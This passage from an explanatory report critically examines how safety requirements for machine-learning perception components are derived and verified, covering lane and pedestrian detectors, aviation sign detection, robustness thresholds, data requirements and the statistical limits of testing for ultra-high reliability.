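The accuracy figure comes from a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row. Successive frames look alike, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely. Shahbeigi and colleagues represent this with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame and conclude that the model's error rate per frame may be at most 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

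They don't give the formula, and simple compounding does not produce their answer. Since 1.05¹⁴³ is about 1,070, an error rate that grew by that much and still ended below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ would have to start below 5.6 × 10⁻¹³. A different formula does give 0.027. It multiplies together the error probabilities of all 143 frames, each 5 per cent higher than the last:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≈ 0.027.

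If this is the team's formula, it is flawed because the "probability", starting from 0.027, passes 1 at the 76th frame and reaches about 28 at the last. If the probability is capped at 1, the same model permits an error rate of 0.24. The table shows how much the permitted error rate depends on what the engineer assumes about successive errors.

| Assumption about successive errors | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
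|---|---|
| Once wrong, the model stays wrong for the whole run | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Each frame's error probability is 5% higher than the last, with values above 1 allowed | 0.027 |
| The same, but the probability stops at 1 | 0.24 |
| Errors are independent | 0.86 |

With the same target and the same 143 frames, the permitted error rate ranges from less than one in a billion to 86 per cent, depending on the assumption. Only measurements of how long a model's errors last could show which assumption is closest, and the study contains none to support the factor of 1.05. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise the worst case and say that developers must eliminate failures that a particular input reliably triggers. They add that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and restarts the safety process. This rule is sensible, but it means that the calculation does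 not cover the most dangerous errors.

The units also don't match. The target for perception is a rate per hour, but the calculation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a run of 1.43 seconds. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs, end to end. If each had that probability of failure, the probability of a failure in an hour would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 150 times the limit for the whole car.

The team calculates a figure of 0.973 but sets the requirement at 0.889, explaining that it balanced the calculation against protection elsewhere in the design and "offline validation results". This raises the permitted error rate from 0.027 to 0.111, which allows about four times as many wrong frames. The choice may be defensible, because a lane tracker can smooth over many brief errors. But the study has no calculation showing that the tracker reduces errors fourfold, so the requirement the developer has to meet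 is a judgement.

### Recall, precision and position

For recall and precision, the team reuses the cap of 0.027 on wrong frames and adds a cap of 0.798 on frames in which the model reports no marking, whether or not one is there. The second cap is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is correct if frames are independent. The study therefore treats frames as linked when it calculates errors but as independent when it calculates missing detections.

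Shahbeigi and colleagues say they explored the combinations that satisfy both caps and arrived at 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision. The caps alone would allow recall as low as 0.88 and precision as low as 0.87, so the final figures must also depend on the component's other requirements or on judgement. Meeting the final figures also doesn't guarantee meeting the cap on errors. Suppose that a marking is in view in nearly every frame, as on most highways, and that a test of 1,000 frames gives 907 correct detections, 89 misses and 4 false markings. Recall is 0.911, precision is 0.996 and accuracy is 0.907, so the model meets all three requirements. But it is wrong in 9.3 per cent of frames, and the calculated maximum is 2.7 per cent.

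The accuracy requirement of at least 0.889 has no effect, because any model that meets the limits on recall and precision must have an accuracy of about 0.906 or more.

The position requirement has a different fault, which is that it sets a limit in metres on mean squared error. Mean squared error averages squared distances, so it is measured in square metres, and a limit in metres has no definite meaning. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of √0.66, or 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate. Averaging over a whole test would also hide long-lasting errors. In ten seconds of driving, a model could place the markings 2 metres out for 150 frames in a row and 0.1 metres out in the other 850. It would pass with a mean squared error of 0.61 square metres, even though the position was badly wrong for longer than the permitted 143 frames.

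This is how the main steps divide between calculation and judgement:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole car | 10⁻⁸ per hour | Chosen before the derivation starts |
| Share for perception | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | Allocation, using published failure rates |
| Position error | 0.66 m for 143 frames | Calculation from the safe area of the road for the 0.66 m; the working for both figures is left to a later paper |
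| Shortest marking that counts | 30 cm | Judgement, to be revised after tests |
| Growth of errors | 1.05 per frame | Assumption |
| Cap on wrong frames | 0.027 | Calculation, apparently using impossible probabilities |
| Accuracy | 0.889 | Judgement |
| Cap on frames without a detection | 0.798 | Calculation, assuming independence |
| Recall and precision | 0.910 and 0.995 | Partly calculation; the two caps do not yield them |
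| Squared position error | "0.66 m" | Copied from the position limit, with the wrong unit |

Shahbeigi and colleagues limited their short paper to the practical difficulties and promised the full derivations in a follow-up, which may answer some of these points but does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. The study is still more useful than a bare list of thresholds would be, because it traces each model requirement to the component requirements above it and to a stated reason, so a reviewer can find the weak steps.

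### A shorter derivation from aviation

Pai's example is easier to check. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for no-entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The hazard assessment allows the ML component to miss a sign in no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. In the time available the model examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of missing it in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

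Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves some margin. A miss rate of 0.1 is the same as a recall of 0.9, so the developer gets a familiar score, and anyone with a calculator can trace it back to the hazard.

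The weak point is again the assumption of independence. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent but argues the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as nobody relies on it when testing. Testers must use realistic sequences and check the limit per taxi operation as well as the miss rate per image. The check per operation would catch a model that fails on the same signs every time, like the one that never found the twentieth stop sign. With a recall of 0.9, such a model would miss signs 500 times as often as the hazard assessment allows.

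Pai also compares the result with earlier work on the same braking system by Dmitriev and colleagues, who confirmed a sign after 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. By Pai's formula, that combination fails about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice Pai's limit. The two teams worked from much the same hazard assessment but set different recall targets, 0.81 for Dmitriev and 0.9 for Pai. Pai could identify the cause, a different statistical formula with a weak justification, because both teams had published their reasoning.

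### Robustness: the same performance in changing conditions

A performance requirement states how well the model must do, and a robustness requirement states the range of conditions in which it must do that well. A single average can hide a failure in one condition. If it rains on 5 per cent of a car's journeys, a lane detector with an accuracy of 0.99 in dry weather and 0.20 in rain scores 0.95 overall. It comfortably passes the York threshold despite being useless in the rain.

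Shahbeigi and colleagues avoid this by dividing the operating domain into partial domains. They set performance requirements for one, such as a highway in sunshine, then change one attribute at a time and set requirements for each new combination until the partial domains cover everything relevant. As with the office robot, only attributes that affect the detector matter, which includes road surface quality but probably not air temperature. The method prevents good results in good weather from compensating for poor results in bad weather, but each partial domain needs its own test data, and the study doesn't show how many the lane detector would need.

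Dividing the domain does not determine how much rain or frost the model must tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, answer this by measuring human performance. They altered photographs, some of which showed cars, in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and camera noise. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The team scored the visible damage to each image from 0 to 1 and looked for the score at which people's performance fell significantly.

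For frost, people remained as accurate as on the original pictures up to a score of 0.84, and their answers remained consistent up to 0.91. These limits become two requirements for a model. Its accuracy must not fall when frost damages images by up to 0.84, and its answers must be as stable at scores up to 0.91 as they are under barely visible changes. The second requirement needs no labels, so it is easy to check on images from the place where the system will work.

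Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers of the time. None met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came close. Frost reduced accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on the higher-resolution photographs, but by 2 to 5 points on a set of very small images. The standard robustness benchmarks would have given different results because they use a few preset strengths of each alteration. In the higher-resolution set, the benchmark did not reach the limit of what people can tolerate for frost, blur and noise, and it exceeded that limit for brightness. One model ranked second for compressed images in a benchmark but last of seven for the stability of its answers.

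The rule has a serious gap because it compares a model only with its own performance on clear images. A detector that finds 70 per cent of cars on a fine day complies if it still finds 70 per cent in frost. A project also needs an absolute performance requirement.

The limits also apply only to one kind of image. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on the larger photographs and 0.61 on the tiny ones, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. Hu and colleagues excluded changes over time, such as a wiper crossing the view. A driver normally watches the road for longer than a fifth of a second, so people might tolerate more image damage when driving than in the experiment, which would make the limits too lenient.

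### Requirements on the data

A developer controls a model's behaviour largely through the examples it learns from, so the data needs requirements too. Under AMLAS, the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows what these properties mean for a self-driving car in Britain that has to stop when somebody is using a crossing.

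From 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, miss each of them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The team derives the 50 metres from a car that brakes comfortably on a damp road from 60 kilometres per hour, losing 20 kilometres per hour every second. But that car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 kilometres per hour, which takes only 25 metres. Losing 10 kilometres per hour every second would give exactly 50. The longer distance adds a safety margin, but the detector must then recognise people who look much smaller in the picture.

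The position limit shows how a requirement on the model becomes one on the labels. People draw a box around each pedestrian in the training and test images, and the team scores the model against those boxes. If a box cut off an outstretched arm, the model's position estimate could appear to be within 50 centimetres when it was not. Each box must therefore contain the whole person. It must also be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in any direction, because oversized boxes would train the model to detect people where the road is clear.

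Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 data requirements and checked a public collection of driving videos, called JAAD, against them. Some of the results were:

| Property | Requirement | What the team found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings of types found on UK roads | Recordings from North America and Eastern Europe, with no pelican crossings |
| Relevance | Camera position like that of the car | Below the mirror instead of above it, which the team accepted |
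| Completeness | The environmental conditions in the operating domain | Some rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Completeness | Pedestrians of all relevant kinds | Children and a man with a buggy, but no disabled people, runners or umbrellas |
| Completeness | Distances up to the one needed for the decision to stop | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
| Completeness | The effects of faults, such as a scratched lens | None |
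| Accuracy | Every pedestrian correctly labelled | Little information on how anyone had checked the labels |
| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers |

A detector trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Pedestrians far from the car look small, so the detector was weakest at the distances where it was most needed. In snow the miss rate for these smaller pedestrians was lower, at 39 per cent, but the videos showed only snow lying on the ground, not falling. Videos labelled "snow" can therefore satisfy a completeness check without testing the condition that the engineers had in mind.

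The weakest part of the study is the wording of its data requirements. The data must include a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians, distances and obstructions, but the team never defines "sufficient". Two reviewers could disagree about whether 40 pictures of people with umbrellas are enough. A more testable version would name the conditions and set a minimum number of examples for each, with a reason for the number.

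Balance can also conflict with the need for representative data. Pai's calculation requires test images that reflect what the aircraft will meet, while a balanced dataset deliberately contains more of whatever is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of pedestrians at a crossing are children, and that a detector finds 95 per cent of adults and 75 per cent of children. A representative test gives a recall of about 0.95, which hides the detector's poor recall for children. A test with equal numbers of adults and children gives 0.85, which is too low as an estimate for the street. The developer can train on the balanced set but should report recall separately for each group and weight the results by how often each group uses the crossing.

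*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives two medical examples of how much these properties matter. A model for predicting acute kidney failure learned from records in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were men. In a study of eye disease, one model's apparent errors fell by 30 per cent after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote, so part of its original error rate had come from the labels.

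### Whether the training data are the requirements

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, go further and assert that training data capture the requirements the finished model should satisfy. In conventional aviation software, engineers break a high-level requirement down into low-level ones, detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. Banks and Ashmore point out that nobody writes low-level requirements for a trained network. The training examples serve that purpose instead, so engineers should examine them as carefully as written requirements.

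They adapt the checks in the airborne software standard into nine areas where a team needs confidence. The data must match the intent of the high-level requirement, be free of bias, be sufficient, and be correct in form and meaning. They must also cover both normal and abnormal behaviour, be consistent, conform to standards, suit the computer that will run the model, and be verifiable.

Banks and Ashmore's invented example is a network that tells an unmanned aircraft whether it has landed on a rough strip, using its accelerometers, laser altimeter and airspeed. To cover abnormal behaviour, the data should include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. Keeping the data consistent is harder. A very smooth landing on wet ground may produce almost the same readings as flight, because the vibration is slight and the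 laser reflects off the water. The data would then contain nearly identical inputs labelled "landing" and "in air". Training cannot separate them, so the designers may need another sensor. Finding that conflict in the data is much cheaper than finding it in flight, which is a good reason to treat data as seriously as Banks and Ashmore propose.

Their claim has limits, some of which they acknowledge. The nine areas appear necessary, but they have not shown that these are sufficient, and direct verification may be impossible because the data are meant to teach general behaviour. The model's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm and the network's structure, so two models trained on the same examples can give different outputs for new ones.

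Examples are also incomplete as requirements. A picture labelled "pedestrian" shows one right answer, but it doesn't show how often the model may get such pictures wrong, or that missing a child on the crossing is worse than missing an adult on the pavement. The problem is worst for rare dangers. Hawkins and colleagues observe that leaving requirements implicit in the data appeals to developers but is a serious problem for events such as accidents, which seldom appear in the data. If the JAAD videos were the requirement, it would not cover fog. Testing the model on more videos from the same source would not reveal the omission, because those videos would lack fog too. Somebody has to write the requirement for fog first and then look for fog in the data.

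### Signs of a weak derivation

A threshold borrowed from a benchmark is usually easy to recognise, because its metric is popular among researchers and has no obvious connection with the hazard. The 29 per cent miss rate in the pedestrian study comes from a metric that researchers commonly use to compare detectors, and that averages results over many settings for false alarms. The car's developers need to know whether the detector, at one particular setting, misses a person in more than one frame in five from 50 metres away, and Gauerhof and colleagues say they could not yet test that. A benchmark score can help a team choose between two candidate models, but it should not appear in the safety requirements unless somebody has shown what it means for the car.

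It is harder to detect a threshold that a team has set to match what its model already achieves. The lane-centring study cites offline validation results in support of 0.889, which raises this suspicion, but it reports no model's scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the threshold was fitted to a model. A reviewer can ask for a dated record showing that the team fixed the threshold before testing. The reviewer can also make the system target ten times stricter and ask for the new threshold. Pai's formula gives one immediately. If the team's threshold doesn't change, it was never derived from the target. Engineers may reasonably look at what current models can do, but if the best model falls short of the derived threshold, the remedy is to change the system, for instance by lowering the car's speed or adding a sensor.

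The most common weakness in these examples is scoring single frames, which matters most where harm comes from errors that persist. At 100 frames a second, a lane detector processes 360,000 frames an hour. With an accuracy of 0.889, it gets about 40,000 of them wrong. If it errs on every ninth frame, the tracker can probably ignore each error, and the car stays in its lane. If the errors come in runs of 150, the detector exceeds the limit of 143 frames about 266 times an hour, but the requirement on perception allows this roughly once in 200 million hours. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the requirement on the model, like the requirement on the car, should limit how many times per hour of driving the position error stays above 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames.

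## Checking that the requirements are right and that they are met

In an invented example, a lane detector passes every test its developers set. It finds 95 per cent of lane markings, 99.8 per cent of its reports are correct, and it places each marking within 5 centimetres of its true position. The car then reaches roadworks where the crew has painted temporary lines but left the old ones in place. The detector reports the old lines accurately, and the car follows them into the closed lane. More tests against the same requirements would not reveal the problem, because the developers never required the detector to tell current markings from obsolete ones.

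Validating the requirements is meant to find gaps like this, mainly through argument and expert review. Verification checks whether a trained model meets its requirements, mainly using statistics.

### Well-defined, complete and valid

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to argue that requirements are right. The London consultancy Adelard produced it for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. The main claim in its requirements template is that a system which meets its requirements will be acceptably safe. Three other claims support this one: that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. "Valid" has a narrower meaning here than "validation" does in "validation of requirements", which covers all three claims.

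Requirements are well-defined if they are, among other things, unambiguous, consistent, feasible and testable. The evidence might include minutes of a review by people who know the system, its intended use and how to test ML, and a process for keeping the requirements up to date. York's limit of "0.66 m" on a squared error would fail such a review because it has no definite meaning. For an ML component, the template extends the claim to the training data, which must also be representative of the place where the system will work.

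A complete set of requirements covers every hazard the team has identified and all relevant laws, policies and standards. The team can support a claim of completeness with a table that lists each hazard, its requirements and the reason those requirements are enough. Such a table would have revealed the gap in the lane detector's requirements only if somebody had listed roadworks as a hazard.

Valid requirements are strict enough that meeting them makes the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Evidence of validity includes a risk assessment, simulations, experience from similar projects and a comparison of the costs and benefits of further measures. An ML component also needs an analysis that translates its scores into risk. York's accuracy threshold of 0.889 is clear, but it permits long runs of wrong frames, and nobody has shown that it is valid.

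Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which experts looked for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Five of the defeaters in their table are given below, with invented examples for the lane detector:

| Defeater | Claims it weakens | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers in the requirements may be wrong | Well-defined, valid | A limit on single frames, when harm comes from runs of frames | Use conservative figures; have ML experts help to translate scores into risk |
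| Nobody can identify every hazardous event | Complete | Old lines left at roadworks | Search for accident sequences in simulation |
| It may be hard to derive simulation tests from the requirements | Well-defined, valid | "Visible" has no definition that a simulator can use | Review the test cases, add more, and test at several levels |
| The machine's decision may sway the person who reviews it | Valid | A driver trusts the lane display and does not look up | Train operators, add checks and make the displays clear |
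| The requirements may miss long-term problems | Complete, valid | The camera slips out of alignment over two years | Look for such problems in a HAZOP |

The team adds evidence against each defeater until it can restate the doubt as an ordinary claim. The table is a useful prompt, but many of its responses amount to more review or testing, with no rule for how much is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may reduce a doubt without removing it, and that anyone who distrusts the review panel will also distrust its list of doubts.

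AMLAS suggests checking the requirements more directly by simulating a car whose detector only just meets them. This works best if the team arranges the permitted errors in the most harmful way, for example by putting all the missed markings on one sharp bend instead of scattering them at random. If the simulated car leaves its lane, the requirements are too weak, however well the real detector performs.

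### How many tests a claim needs

If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a team needs enough failure-free cases that a model failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

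The table applies this to York's recall and precision requirements and to its limit for the whole car. The last column shows what happens if one failure occurs during the test.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 0.91 | 32 markings | 51 markings |
| Precision above 0.995 | 598 reports | 947 reports |
| Fewer than one lane departure in 100 million hours | About 300 million hours | About 474 million hours |

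One car driving day and night would take about 34,000 years to cover 300 million hours. The 32 markings might take an afternoon to collect and label, but a test that small would reject many good models. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 has only a 19 per cent chance of finding all 32, so a sensible team would plan a larger test that allows some misses.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to the death rate on American roads, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.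 Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

### Why component tests do not add up to a system claim

The failure rate of the whole system is hard to calculate from tests of its parts, though those tests are easier to run. Recall and precision are measured on individual frames, while the car's safety depends on how long errors last. The parts may also fail together.

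Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the car leaves its lane only if the lane detector and a separate map-based check both fail in the same hour, and that each fails once in 10,000 hours. A team could support each figure with about 30,000 failure-free hours, which would take 100 cars less than two weeks. If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour with a probability of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

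which is the limit for the car. But roadworks can confuse the detector and also make the map wrong. If just one detector failure in 100 happens where the map check fails too, the car leaves its lane once in a million hours, or 100 times too often.

To rule this out by testing, the team would have to show that fewer than one detector failure in 10,000 coincides with a map failure. They would need to observe about 30,000 detector failures with no map failure at the same time. At one detector failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the whole car would take.

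*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about programs that separate teams write for the same task. It concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explained why the assumption is likely to be wrong. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Fog, for example, can make the same image hard for two vision models.

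### Two older arguments about software

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. That implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

They also asked whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from how much the rate fell as they removed faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

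Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may also introduce a new fault of any size, so only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence in the program. This matters even more for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one error can change its outputs on other inputs. Without separate evidence that the new model is no worse, the team can't count failure-free operation from before the retraining.

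Their central argument concerns what an assessor is entitled to believe. If an assessor who knew nothing about a system beforehand has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure, they put the chance that it will run for another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. The assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to expect even odds of a billion more.

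According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at level 4, but warns that it is very hard to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. These arguments do not rule out the existence of very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They object to claiming such reliability before a system has a long record of use.

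### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system from its design, its development records and earlier products. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results without claiming too much. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the basic form. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90 per cent confident that the developers met their design goal. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

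Let b be the highest acceptable chance of failure, ε the stricter goal the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's confidence, before testing, that they achieved it. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just does so, and one that misses it is only just worse than b. After n independent cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is acceptable is then at least

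θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the slicer, suppose the camera may miss no more than one hand in 1,000 and its developers aimed for one in 10,000. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the maker needs the following tests:

| Confidence before testing that the camera meets its goal | Hands needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 10 per cent | 5,710 |

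The earlier formula, which ignores prior knowledge, requires 2,995 tests. Good prior evidence can therefore reduce testing a lot, but an assessor who is only 50 per cent confident needs more than 2,995 tests.

Even with these savings, testing the car against its target would take too long. Suppose the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the car leaves its lane less than once in a billion hours, which is ten times better than required. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that it meets the required limit would still take about 83 million hours of testing without a lane departure. After 10,000 such hours, the assessor's confidence would have risen by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so nearly all of it would have to come from evidence gathered before the test.

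A developer's track record is one source of such evidence, but it has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n projects so far, its chance of succeeding on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), assuming the projects are equally similar and nothing else is known. After ten successes, the chance is 11 in 12, or about 92 per cent. Few developers could show that ten earlier products had all met a target like the car's.

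*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. It argues that operational testing matters more for ML because ML rules out most established ways of gaining assurance.

Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who doubt that test cases are independent. They find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing record of success can eventually reduce that confidence. In some situations, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than one with none. A plausible explanation is that a long run without failures also fits a system whose failures come in rare but long bursts, while a few isolated failures are some evidence against such bursts.

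### Simulation and sampled scenarios

A team can also run more tests than any fleet could drive. In their notes on the golf-cart trials, Bloomfield and colleagues compare four kinds of test:

| Test | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car and surroundings | Cheap; covers many conditions, including crashes, without danger | Artificial images; no bumps, wet equipment or temperature changes |
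| Real equipment with simulated surroundings | Shows how the equipment performs, with little danger | Inputs may still be unrealistic, and people may behave differently |
| Test track | Real inputs, including unplanned events | Hard to repeat, and hard to trace the cause of a fault |
| Public road | Real inputs and real traffic | No control over conditions, and danger to other people |

The team's fully simulated tests needed a very powerful computer and several compromises. The lidar simulation was so slow that the team limited it to the 30 degrees directly ahead. The simulator processed about 57 seconds of driving in a minute, so the delay kept growing. Because timing also varied between runs, a different result after a software update might have come from the simulator instead of the update.

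Computers are much faster than in the 1990s, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation now makes very extensive testing possible. They warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the test oracle, which decides if each result is correct, ever passes a wrong one.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor sees a 1 per cent chance that the simulator cannot reproduce some condition that defeats the lane detector, and that in this case the real car would leave its lane once in 100,000 hours. This possibility alone adds

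0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

to the expected failure rate, ten times the car's limit. A billion more hours in the same simulator would not reduce it. The team would have to compare the simulator with real driving.

Scenario sampling uses simulation more efficiently by concentrating on rare and dangerous situations. In a simple version, engineers estimate that another car cuts in sharply during heavy rain once in 10,000 hours. They simulate 10,000 variations, and the car leaves its lane in 20 of them. This situation then contributes

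10⁻⁴ × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ lane departures per hour,

which is already 20 times the limit. Meeting the situation 10,000 times on the road would have taken 100 million hours.

The method is better at finding reasons to reject a car than at proving that a car is safe. The result depends on the estimate of how often each situation occurs, and any situation that nobody listed counts as zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an argument by Zhao and colleagues that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and for judging how much risk remains and how realistic the simulation is.

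### Records from vehicles in service

In December 2025, Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars was far too small. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release, whereas a fleet that large would already be in general use. Aviation regulators face the same problem, because they know that most large airliners have had few accidents but must judge at certification whether a new type will be an exception.

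Waymo's tens of millions of driverless miles far exceed what Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for injuries, so researchers can now use fleet data to answer a question about injuries that they could not answer in 2016. The miles are still too few for a firm comparison of deaths, and they came too late to inform the decision to let the first driverless cars onto the road. The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which Strigini says is normally wrong.

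The value of service records also depends on their level of detail. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Their synthetic log has 50,000 decisions made in one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets in daylight, with a single software version. The monitor was right 49,996 times, twice intervened unnecessarily and twice failed to intervene.

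They used conservative Bayesian inference to study what happens when a log records failures but not their type. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The type of failure matters. If only 100 of the 50,000 decisions called for intervention, two misses mean that the monitor failed in 2 per cent of the cases where it was needed, although its overall error rate is 0.008 per cent. If the log records only "four failures", the number of misses could be anything from zero to four.

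Sorting failures into types can be difficult. When the monitor brakes and there is no crash, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened from the recorded data, which brings back the uncertainties of simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct. Their log is synthetic, so it demonstrates the danger but doesn't measure how often it affects real assessments.

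### Dependent, unrepresentative and reused tests

The number of test cases means little if they resemble one another. Suppose a team supports its precision claim with 600 correct reports from six video clips of 100 frames each. With m frames in each clip and a correlation of ρ between the frames of one clip, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent cases as

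n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, the 600 reports provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones, which support a precision of 0.78 rather than 0.995. Salako and Zhao describe several reasons why failures cluster. For example, inputs can stay in a difficult region for some time, or a first error can corrupt the software's internal state. A reviewer should ask how many separate roads, days and journeys the test covers, then plot the failures by time and place. If the failures cluster, the team should count journeys instead of frames.

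Test cases can also be independent but come from the wrong mix of conditions. For example, a detector might miss 0.1 per cent of markings by day and 5 per cent at night. If 3 per cent of the test cases come from night driving, the overall miss rate in the test is about 0.25 per cent. If customers do 30 per cent of their driving at night, the same model misses about 1.6 per cent in use. To notice this, a reviewer needs separate results for each condition and a comparison of the test data with logs from the place of use. A new road layout or camera would require a new comparison.

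Reusing test data is harder to detect, because each individual result looks sound. A model with a true precision of exactly 0.995 has about a 5 per cent chance of producing 598 correct reports in a row. If a team tries 20 such models on the same data and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The team might report only the successful model in good faith. A similar problem would arise if the team studied the failures and retrained the model until they disappeared. A reviewer can ask for a record of every run on the test data, including runs of abandoned models, and for one last test on data that the developers have never seen. A clearly lower score on the new data would suggest that the developers had fitted the model to the old test.

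### What formal verification can add

Mathematical proof avoids sampling. It was powerful for the collision-avoidance networks, which had only a few inputs and a trusted table of correct answers. For an image model, engineers can usually define only a much narrower property, such as that the model's answer for a particular picture will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels. This is called pointwise robustness.

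Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues concluded in the 2021 templates that such proofs added little confidence, because tiny changes of this kind posed very small risks in practice for uses such as self-driving vehicles. Tools have since improved, but the proofs still face the scaling limits that Paterson and colleagues reported. Each proof also covers only the picture it was made for, not the next one the camera takes. Nobody has a formula that describes every image of a lane, which a proof covering all of them would need.

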